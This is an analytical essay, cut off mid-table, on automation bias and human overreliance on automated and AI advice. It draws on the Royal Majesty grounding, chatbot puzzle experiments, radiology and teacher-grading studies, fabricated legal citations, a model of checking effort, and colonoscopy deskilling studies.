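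Experiments had already shown that people usually notice automation failures when monitoring is their only task and miss far more of them when they also have to steer. But competing tasks can't be the whole explanation, because a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias in medical work even when people had only one task. Romeo and Conti (2025) report in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* that Lyell and Coiera concluded the difficulty of checking the machine's answer mattered more than the number of tasks. For example, interpreting a complicated scan may overload a doctor who has nothing else to do.

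Skitka and colleagues also found, as Jovchevski and colleagues explain, that beliefs about computers matter more when contradicting information is easy to see. In earlier work, where that information was in plain view, people who thought computers made better decisions were much more likely to follow wrong advice. When it took effort to find, such beliefs predicted errors only weakly. This suggests that attention determines whether people find the evidence against the machine, and that trust then affects what they do with it.

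Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices show complacency and automation bias, and that neither practice nor instructions to be careful reliably prevents them. Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. People who have used equipment that nearly always works may come to see checking it as a waste of time.

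A second experiment in Skitka's report tested the effect of training on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some students learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. This group followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 for students who had heard only that they could verify. Telling students that they had to verify made no reliable difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction. No form of training reduced omission errors.

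A second crew member didn't help either. However, the experimenters had given the co-pilots 75 multiplication problems to work on, so this is weak evidence about a second person whose only job is to watch. The training lasted only part of one session, so we can't tell from it what months of practice with failing equipment would do.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, describes in detail how the error began and why it lasted.

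The ship left Bermuda around noon on 9 June. Within about 70 minutes its GPS receiver had permanently lost the satellite signal because the antenna cable had come loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed, and no longer corrected for wind or current. Over the next 33 hours the ship drifted off its route by an average of half a mile an hour.

The receiver did signal the change. It chirped for one second, displayed "SOL" and "DR" on a screen three inches high, and marked its data as invalid. But no one had connected the external alarm the receiver could operate, and the autopilot didn't respond to the invalid marking because its designers hadn't expected a GPS receiver to send anything except satellite positions. The watch officers all testified that they hadn't seen the letters, though they knew what the letters meant.

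As a safeguard, the autopilot also made its own dead-reckoning estimate and was set to sound an alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was doing dead reckoning too, both estimates depended on heading and speed, so they could agree and both be wrong. The master, as the captain is called, checked the positions on the paper chart and then the map on the radar display. Both were based on the GPS, so he had less evidence than he seemed to have, like the radiologists who counted the same X-ray twice.

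Independent evidence was available during the last few hours:

| Time on 10 June | Evidence | What the officers did |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45–19:20 | A radar target appeared where the first buoy of the Boston traffic lane should have been | The chief officer took it for the buoy, although glare kept him from seeing it |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing more |
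| By 21:45 | The second buoy hadn't appeared | The second officer told the master that he had seen it |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report and kept course |
| 22:20 | The ship veered sharply | The second officer switched to manual steering |

The ship ran aground at 22:25. The red lights were probably from radio towers on Nantucket, which sailors can't normally see from the traffic lanes. A shallow-water alarm should also have gone off during the last hour, but the crew had left it at its harbour setting of zero.

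The second officer testified that he reported the second buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and because the radar might have failed to pick the buoy up. Jovchevski and colleagues would call this strong automation bias, since he knew of evidence against the machine and explained it away. In the weak form, the person never consults the evidence. The ship had a second positioning system, Loran-C, which gave the correct position after the grounding, but the second officer said he didn't normally use it to check the GPS.

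Some points remain uncertain. The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. His account is hard to believe if Loran-C was working properly, since the GPS position must have been wrong by much more than that. At about 20:42 a fishing boat tried to radio a cruise ship in the area, and somebody later asked the fishermen to change channels. The cruise line said the speaker might have been the second officer, but the NTSB couldn't confirm it.

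In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB cited the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. It also cited the cruise line's failure to train its officers properly and deficiencies in the system's design and procedures. None of the four officers had served on a ship with an integrated bridge before. The second officer had received three weeks of on-the-job training, which also covered his other duties, and had taken no exam. Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems should "fail obviously", but this receiver kept sending plausible positions after it lost the satellite signal. The autopilot's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in watching a system that worked faultlessly.

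Later accounts of the accident are less accurate. In *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty*, Marx writes of the "loss of vessel" and blames "navigational complacency" and fatigue, among other causes. But tugs freed the ship the next evening, and it was carrying passengers again two weeks after the accident. The NTSB didn't mention fatigue in its probable cause, and the second officer testified that he had slept about seven hours and then napped for two before his watch.

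### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) objected that complacency is often a new name for the behavior it is supposed to explain. An investigator sees that an officer didn't check the GPS, calls him complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason he didn't check. "Overreliance" has the same weakness, since saying it caused the grounding adds little to the fact that the officers accepted a wrong position. The loose cable, the unconnected alarm and the missing training explain much more.

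The label can also lead people to blame whoever was on duty. Majesty Cruise Line released the second officer after the accident. The autopilot's manufacturer had offered classroom and simulator training at extra cost, but the company hadn't bought it, and no international rule required it.

Neville Moray argued that even a good operator sometimes misses a failure, because nobody can watch every instrument all the time and it makes sense to check reliable ones less often. Suppose one check in 50 reveals something the machine missed. Checking is then worthwhile only if catching that problem justifies the effort of 50 checks. To show that an operator was complacent, an investigator has to show that the operator checked less often than she should have, given what she could have known beforehand, and a missed failure doesn't prove that.

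Some researchers replied by measuring how people check machines before making an error. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated plant, and recorded which readings they consulted to verify each diagnosis. Participants generally consulted too few, and those who accepted a false diagnosis had checked especially little. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, but still not enough. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tracked the eye movements of air traffic controllers using an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid failed to report a conflict, the controllers who missed it had looked at the radar less than those who noticed it.

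The charge of circularity doesn't apply to these results, because the experimenters measured checking separately from the error it was supposed to explain. The results only partly resolve Moray's objection, since someone still has to decide how much checking is enough. The simulated flights provide some evidence that students with the aid checked the gauges too little. Neglecting the gauges could have been a sensible trade if it had let them steer better, but they didn't steer significantly better than the students without the aid, and they reported as much effort. The case is clearer on the *Royal Majesty*, because comparing the GPS with a second receiver takes little time and a grounding can be disastrous.

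Measuring attention still doesn't settle who is at fault. Jovchevski and colleagues associate failing to consult available evidence with negligence, except when the operator's workload is unreasonable. If Bainbridge is even roughly right about attention, some monitoring jobs also deserve an exception because too little happens in them. It would have been unreasonable to expect the officers to watch a small screen for 33 hours in case two letters appeared, but it was reasonable to expect the second officer to act when a buoy failed to appear and lookouts reported lights that shouldn't have been there.

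## Why people accept wrong answers from current AI systems

The GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* gave the officers a position with no reasons for it. A chatbot usually explains its answer, so a user who wonders whether it is right can examine the explanation. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, suggest that users often don't. They call adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and they tested for it in three experiments.

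### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Participants solved seven puzzles from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. Gizmodo gives a well-known example of this type: if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The intuitive answer is 100 minutes, but the correct answer is 5 because each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes.

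In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as often as they liked. The experimenters instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the intuitive wrong answer to the others. Every answer came with a short explanation, and participants didn't know about these instructions.

Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles, and then accepted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 14 (the abstract gives the loss as 15). The solve rates for people with access include puzzles on which they never opened the chat, so the effect on those who asked was probably larger.

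Participants using the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles on average (71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong), compared with 45.8% for people working alone. The chatbot therefore helped on average even though it was wrong half the time. Its wrong answers did limited damage because many people would have made the same mistakes anyway. If participants had behaved the same way with a less accurate chatbot, it would still have helped as long as it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles.

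Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, about twice the rise in their accuracy. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from it weren't significantly less confident. In the third experiment, where participants rated each answer separately, they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

### Time pressure, incentives and feedback

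The second experiment had 485 participants, and about half of them had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In the third, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. In both experiments, everyone could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle. The table shows the share of puzzles that participants solved.

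| Condition | Without the chatbot | With access to it |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | about 51% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Third, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Third, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

Time pressure reduced accuracy by 13 or 14 points, with or without the chatbot. Shaw and Nave argue that AI can soften this effect, because people who used the chatbot at least twice still solved 71.3% of the puzzles under time pressure when it was right. When it was wrong, they solved only 12.1%. Participants chose how much to use it, so frequent users may also have differed in other ways.

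Incentives and feedback had a larger effect on how people handled wrong answers. Participants who received them overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others, and also accepted slightly more of its right ones. Shaw and Nave conclude that these measures reduce surrender but don't eliminate it.

But incentives and feedback didn't reduce the harm from wrong answers. Participants who had both solved 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, 19 percentage points less than they managed alone. For the other participants, the drop was 12 points. The unaided figures are based on one puzzle per person, so the two drops may not really differ. Incentives and feedback made people better at solving puzzles by themselves, so a wrong answer could lower their accuracy more. Shaw and Nave always combined incentives with feedback, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

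### Can final answers show surrender?

Shaw and Nave distinguish surrender from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps control of the reasoning. Nave explains in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that in surrender, the person adopts the AI's decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred".

To distinguish surrender from offloading, the researchers looked at puzzles on which a participant had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Participants accepted the wrong answer in 73.2% of these cases, which the researchers counted as surrender. In 19.7%, participants rejected it and found the right answer, which counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, they rejected it but gave another wrong answer.

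This scoring doesn't match the definitions, which concern how a person thinks. Someone who had already reached the answer of 100 minutes, asked the chatbot to check it and got the same answer would count as having surrendered. So would someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. A participant who distrusted the chatbot and solved the puzzle herself would count as offloading, although she had delegated none of the work.

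A rough calculation suggests that in about two-thirds of the cases counted as surrender in the first experiment, the participant would probably have been wrong without the chatbot. When the chatbot had a wrong answer to a puzzle, participants consulted it 52.8% of the time and accepted 79.8% of the wrong answers they saw, so they accepted a wrong answer on about 42% of these puzzles. Yet their accuracy on them was only 14 points below that of people working alone. A participant who would have been wrong anyway may still have accepted the answer without thinking, but we can't tell from her final answer whether she did.

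The experiments show that the chatbot's wrong answers caused people to make errors, because the puzzles it got wrong were chosen at random. To also show surrender, an experimenter would need to know what people thought before they asked the chatbot and how they checked its reply.

### Radiologists and the cancers AI missed

Wrong advice also affects radiologists, who have more training for their task than Shaw and Nave's participants had for theirs. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues published a pilot study in *Radiology* in July 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten specialists read mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas and gave each a score. Cameras tracked their eye movements.

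The final set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark. A typical reader found ten of those 14 cancers without the AI but only five or six with it. Median sensitivity, the share of these cancers that readers detected, fell from 71% to 39%.

The readers also searched these images slightly less. They fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted an average of 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These changes look small compared with the drop of almost half in the number of cancers detected. The readers may have barely searched a few images, which the averages wouldn't show, but they probably also looked at some cancers and dismissed them because the AI hadn't marked them.

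The AI also marked harmless areas on 14 normal mammograms, and readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with it, up from 21% without it. On one normal image, where the marks had scores of only 10% and 35%, the number of readers who wrongly flagged something fell from six to two. The low scores may have reassured them. Or readers may simply have become less willing to flag anything in the second round, which would explain both results. This is hard to rule out because everyone read without AI first.

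Other studies have found that false alarms do mislead people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers didn't change their ratings. *The message matters*, an article on computer-aided detection, cites research in which wrong marks led people to raise more false alarms. It also cites studies in which people missed more cancers when the aid failed to mark them than when they had no aid, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' main result.

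In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, experience only partly protected radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. The 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The radiologists had some reason to trust the product, because the first ten suggestions were all correct to make it seem credible.

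### What the "AI" label changes

None of these results shows that people accept bad advice because it comes from a machine. A colleague might mislead a radiologist just as easily. An experimenter can test this by giving everyone the same advice and changing only its supposed source.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's five answers to an exercise, a list of which were correct, and a grade of 5 out of 10. Some read that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had. The grade was always wrong, because the student had either four correct answers and deserved an 8, or one correct answer and deserved a 2. The teachers then gave their own grades.

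When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the fair grade on average. When the grade was labeled as coming from an AI, the gap was about 0.3 points (22%) wider after statistical adjustment. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

The AI label mattered in one of the two cases, but most of the error had nothing to do with AI. The suggested grade was three points off, and teachers who saw a colleague's harsh grade corrected only about half of this, although the list showed them which answers were right. Seeing any suggested grade seems to have made them correct too little. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the AI label "substantially reduced the likelihood of correction", but the 22% refers to the size of the remaining error, not to how many teachers corrected the grade.

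Goulas and colleagues explain the result mainly by how able teachers thought the AI was. This is hard to reconcile with their data, in which teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both the harsh and the lenient case. The researchers also asked about ability only after the teachers had graded. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, more educated or more confident with technology, but the researchers advise caution about comparing these groups.

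In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance that was wrong half the time. Some participants were told the guidance came from an AI, and others were told it came from people. The stated source did not significantly affect participants' accuracy or how often they agreed with the guidance.

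Participants agreed with correct guidance on 76% of faces and with incorrect guidance on 43%. Pearson and colleagues take this as a sign that people used the guidance strategically. However, people in an earlier study judged 67% of the faces correctly without guidance. Someone who ignored the guidance and was equally accurate would agree with it 67% of the time when it was correct and 33% of the time when it was incorrect, which is almost the same difference. The guidance apparently raised agreement by about ten points whether it was right or wrong, and the two effects cancelled out.

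Pearson and colleagues found that, among participants given AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Among participants given human guidance, trust in other people made no difference. They suggest that AI may be "uniquely placed" to bias people, but the trust questionnaire, which asked whether most people are honest, isn't a close equivalent of the one about attitudes to AI.

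Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants who accepted more of an AI's biased advice also tended to trust AI in healthcare more, with a correlation of 0.35. These are all correlations, and both Pearson and colleagues and Shaw and Nave measured attitudes after the task, so using the advice may have influenced the attitudes. Whether a positive attitude is a disadvantage depends on the quality of the advice. In the face experiment, the guidance was no better than a coin toss, so anyone who relied on it was bound to do worse on average, but the same attitude would have helped with an accurate system.

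### Invented court cases

Lawyers have filed court documents that cite nonexistent decisions generated by a chatbot. In 2023, lawyers in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* submitted a brief with several such decisions. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real and received the answer yes.

An invented case described in fluent prose looks like a real one, just as Collins's invented book titles did. But a lawyer can look up a citation in a legal database, so failing to catch an invented case is harder to excuse than a radiologist's failure to see a faint shadow. Asking ChatGPT to confirm its own citation was a weak check because the answer and the confirmation came from the same source, as did the two position estimates on the *Royal Majesty*.

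Counts of such filings show that lawyers sometimes accept invented citations, but not how often, because they include only the filings that a judge or an opponent noticed. They leave out invented cases that nobody has discovered and those that lawyers removed before filing.

### When it is rational to defer

Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", although the word suggests a fault. Someone who can't tell good answers from bad ones should follow whichever source is more accurate, as in the example of the 100 questions.

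By this standard, it was reasonable to accept every answer in the first puzzle experiment, where the chatbot was right about half the time and people working alone were right 46% of the time. It would have been a poor policy for the participants with incentives and feedback, who could solve 64% of the puzzles alone. Participants also couldn't know in advance how accurate the chatbot would be. Someone who had found chatbots reliable on short mathematical problems had good reason to expect the same here, and it wasn't irrational to miss that the experimenters had sabotaged this one.

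A better criticism is that participants could have told good answers from bad. Checking the widget puzzle takes a few seconds once you think about what one machine does. But whether checking is worth the effort depends on the stakes, and participants without incentives earned nothing extra for being right. When participants were paid for accuracy and could see their mistakes, they rejected twice as many wrong answers.

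An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, provides stronger evidence of irrational deference. Participants saw a stranger's earlier choices in a game and decided whether to cooperate with him. Among those who had judged that he very probably wouldn't cooperate, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those whom an AI advised to cooperate. Similar advice from a human expert had no significant effect. It isn't obvious why an AI should be so much better than an expert at predicting a stranger's choice, so these participants probably gave the AI label more weight than it deserved.

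People also reject good advice from machines, so a general warning to trust AI less could do harm.

### What remains wrong with automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that it can be rational to defer to a system that is far more accurate than people and that people can't check in a reasonable time. They object mainly to strong automation bias, the kind the *Royal Majesty*'s second officer showed when he explained away the missing buoy.

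One example is a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, though he isn't confident. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data include too few people with irregular incomes, but he defers because it has usually been right. His low confidence doesn't excuse him, because he has a specific reason to doubt the system in this case. Its overall record is a poor guide to its accuracy on applicants who are underrepresented in its data.

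Real cases are harder to classify. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI assistance. In 67 of them, the expert replaced their own estimate with the AI's. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse, and Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as automation bias. But that count judges each decision by its result, a practice Fok and Weld criticise. Across all 67, switching did slightly more harm than good, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

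Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that strong automation bias compromises autonomy. For example, a radiologist might see a lung nodule with irregular edges in a heavy smoker and think it is suspicious, but discharge the patient because the system classifies it as benign. She would be acting against her own belief. They acknowledge that this applies only to someone who is confident in her judgement. It may apply to even fewer people, because a confident radiologist could take the system's answer as evidence and change her mind, and would then be acting on her belief.

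Another version of the argument blames the organisation. If staff have to give reasons for every departure from a system's recommendation but never for accepting one, they may stop seeing themselves as entitled to judge. Some people even accept outputs they don't believe. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers didn't consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk. Jovchevski's team doesn't classify this as automation bias, because the institution's incentives cause it. Teaching people when to trust a tool won't help much if they already distrust it.

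Jovchevski and colleagues' last argument concerns the duty to exercise judgement. Courts, hospitals and armies keep a person involved in grave decisions so that someone considers the reasons for and against each particular action. A system's good record is a reason to trust it, but doesn't show that treating this particular person in this way is permissible. They consider an error made by deferring to the system morally worse than the same error by a fully autonomous system, because a human was there specifically to prevent it.

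This argument is convincing for a decision to fire a weapon, which requires a moral judgement as well as a prediction, but less so for a diagnosis. A patient mainly wants a correct diagnosis, and she wouldn't benefit if her doctor replaced an accurate answer with a worse one of his own. But she has reason to complain if the hospital presents the doctor's agreement as a second opinion when he only repeated the machine's answer.

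### When errors are rare

All of these experiments had far higher error rates than many current systems. The chatbot and the guidance on faces were wrong half the time, the mammography tool was wrong in 28 of 60 cases, and every grade the teachers saw was wrong. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong.

The harm from accepting wrong answers depends heavily on how often the system is wrong. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 1,000 questions and accepts 80% of its wrong answers, as participants did in the first puzzle experiment. She accepts 400 wrong answers if the chatbot is wrong half the time, but only 8 if it is wrong once in 100 times. Even if she never checked anything, she would accept only 10 at the lower error rate. So the experiments can greatly overstate the harm of deference if their error rates are higher than those in ordinary use.

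They may also overstate how many errors people catch. Pilots and plant operators tend to miss rare failures, and someone who has seen 99 good answers has little reason to expect the next to be bad. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* provides some evidence that people work differently when problems are common. Its test set contained an unusually high proportion of cancers. Radiologists who read it without AI detected markedly more of them than the original screening had, but also raised more false alarms.

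Feedback would probably help less too. In the third puzzle experiment, participants quickly learned from feedback that the chatbot was unreliable. If the chatbot made only one error in 100 answers, they would nearly always learn that they had been right to accept the answer.

Rare errors also take many trials to study. If Shaw and Nave's chatbot had been wrong only 1% of the time, their 9,593 trials would have included fewer than 100 wrong answers, and participants would have asked to see only about half of them.

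## How reliable machines reduce effort and skill

When a machine's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, it makes half as many errors, so the person who checks it has half as much to gain from checking. If she cuts back enough, more errors will get past her than before, and the final decisions will be worse even though the machine is better.

### A small model of checking

The model below is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from data. A machine is right with probability *q*. When it makes an error, the checker catches it with probability *e*. This costs her *c*·*e*²/2 in effort, so each extra bit of vigilance costs more than the last. If catching an error is worth *b* to her, her average gain per case is

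(1 − *q*)·*b*·*e* − *c*·*e*²/2.

This is highest when *e* = (1 − *q*)*b*/*c*, capped at 1. She misses an error in (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*) of all cases. The table uses *b*/*c* = 4.

| Machine is right | Share of its errors she catches | Cases with an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 40% | 6% |
| 95% | 20% | 4% |
| 99% | 4% | just under 1% |

In this example, the most errors get through when the machine is right 87.5% of the time. Above that accuracy, fewer errors get through, although by 99% the checker contributes almost nothing.

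If *c* is 1 and *b* is 4, her combined loss from uncaught errors and effort is 0.48 per case with the 80% machine and 0.32 with the 90% machine. The better machine leaves her better off, so she isn't being careless. But an error may harm her employer or a patient far more than it harms her. Even after counting the effort she saves, the 90% machine is worse overall if an error's total harm to everyone is more than three times its harm to her.

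Raising the stakes for the checker helps, as it did when Shaw and Nave paid puzzle-solvers for correct answers. If *b*/*c* doubles to 8, uncaught errors fall to 2% with the 90% machine and 3% with the 95% machine. But more errors now go uncaught with the more reliable machine, so stronger incentives have moved the problem to more reliable machines without removing it.

The model leaves out false alarms, because the checker never rejects a correct output. It also implies that the checker would catch every error of a machine that is right 75% of the time or less, which is absurd. Professional pride or fear of a lawsuit may keep people checking even when the benefit doesn't justify the effort. The checker in the model also knows *q*, whereas most users have to guess how reliable a machine is.

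### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which a recruiter can investigate a candidate at a fixed cost and be certain of making the right decision. If the cost is a fifth of the value of a right decision, she investigates only when she is less than 80% sure with the machine's help. She investigates every candidate if the machine is useless and has no need to investigate if it is perfect, so she makes mistakes only when the machine is somewhere in between.

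To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelance platform, at their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an OECD survey that tested adults' mathematical skills, so he knew which decisions were correct.

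He randomly assigned the recruiters either no AI or one of three AI tools, whose recommendations were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. He told them in the instructions roughly how accurate their tool was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, and the results cover the other 32. The table combines the unaided group's averages with the paper's estimates of each tool's effect. The middle column is a score from 1 to 10 that also reflects how confident the recruiters were.

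| AI tool | Correct decisions | Confidence-weighted score | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Perfect | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool, although they didn't click on significantly more of its sections.

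The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The gap of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.5). The gap in the confidence-weighted score is borderline (*p* = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments). Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the weaker tool to experienced recruiters, but his estimates are too imprecise to show that experienced and inexperienced recruiters differed.

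Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% tool alone would have beaten the recruiters who used it by more than ten percentage points. Those recruiters rejected about 26 of every 100 recommendations and were correct 74.4% of the time, so about 18 of the rejections must have been wrong and only 8 right. Being "asleep at the wheel" therefore wasn't their main problem. Even recruiters with the perfect tool rejected 15% of its recommendations, after reading that it was right more than 99% of the time.

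The published finding that recruiters with the 75% tool followed it in only 53% of cases is hard to believe. To be as accurate as reported while following it that rarely, they would have had to catch about 95% of its errors, but recruiters without AI judged only 72% of applications correctly.

Recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly, but not significantly, better decisions than those with no AI. Jason Collins also quotes a summary from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* that wrongly describes their decisions as worse. His other objection is to the instructions, which described the 85% tool as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the 75% tool as performing "well" with "some mistakes". If the wording caused the difference, an employer could keep the better tool and describe it more modestly. Collins expects the time result to replicate, but not the accuracy result.

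Later experiments haven't settled the matter. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, radiologists searched mammograms slightly less when they had AI, but they used only one tool, so the experiment couldn't compare better and worse ones. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, workers gave nearly the same weight to a strong language model as to a weak one. That doesn't fit the theory that people scrutinise a better machine less, though the workers may not have known which model was better. So there is reasonable evidence that people put less effort into a task when they have a good machine, but little evidence that improving the machine makes their final decisions worse.

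### Colonoscopy in Poland

Someone who has stopped checking a machine's output can start again when she has a reason to, unless she has lost the skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such a loss at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma.

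In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. A trial there switched the tool on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these unassisted colonoscopies with ones from the three months before the tool arrived. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the tool was introduced, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

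In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the tool arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy didn't change, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight afterwards. These numbers are small, but they don't suggest that the doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

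Because this was an observational study, anything else that changed between autumn and winter could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382, and that the extra work could have affected performance. Budzyń and colleagues had acknowledged this in their article, explaining that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics had room for more patients from the waiting list. If these patients mostly replaced people who would have come for screening, the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of colonoscopies did. But Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped show whether they were rushing.

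Patients in the later group were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for sex and for whether patients were over 60 made almost no difference. But the adjustment can't account for every difference between the groups, because the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to have changed within a few months for reasons other than AI. This is plausible, but it also makes it surprising that AI could have eroded those skills so quickly.

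The detection rate fell much more among the five female doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women did only about a quarter of the unassisted colonoscopies but accounted for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Budzyń and colleagues also found larger falls at the clinics with the highest initial rates. They note that this could be regression to the mean, since unusually high rates tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

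The colonoscopies with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% without AI in the same months but lower than the 28.4% before the tool arrived. The difference from the earlier rate isn't statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials comparing doctors with and without AI may overstate its benefits, because exposure to AI has made the unassisted doctors worse. Alternatively, adenomas may have been rarer among the winter patients, which would have lowered both rates.

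Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. The checking model doesn't account for why doctors would be less careful on days without AI, when nothing else will catch what they miss. The doctors may have kept a habit from the days when they had help.

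### A Norwegian trial and other recent evidence

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of doctors losing skill in only one study, the Polish one. A Norwegian trial provides some evidence against such a loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

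| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
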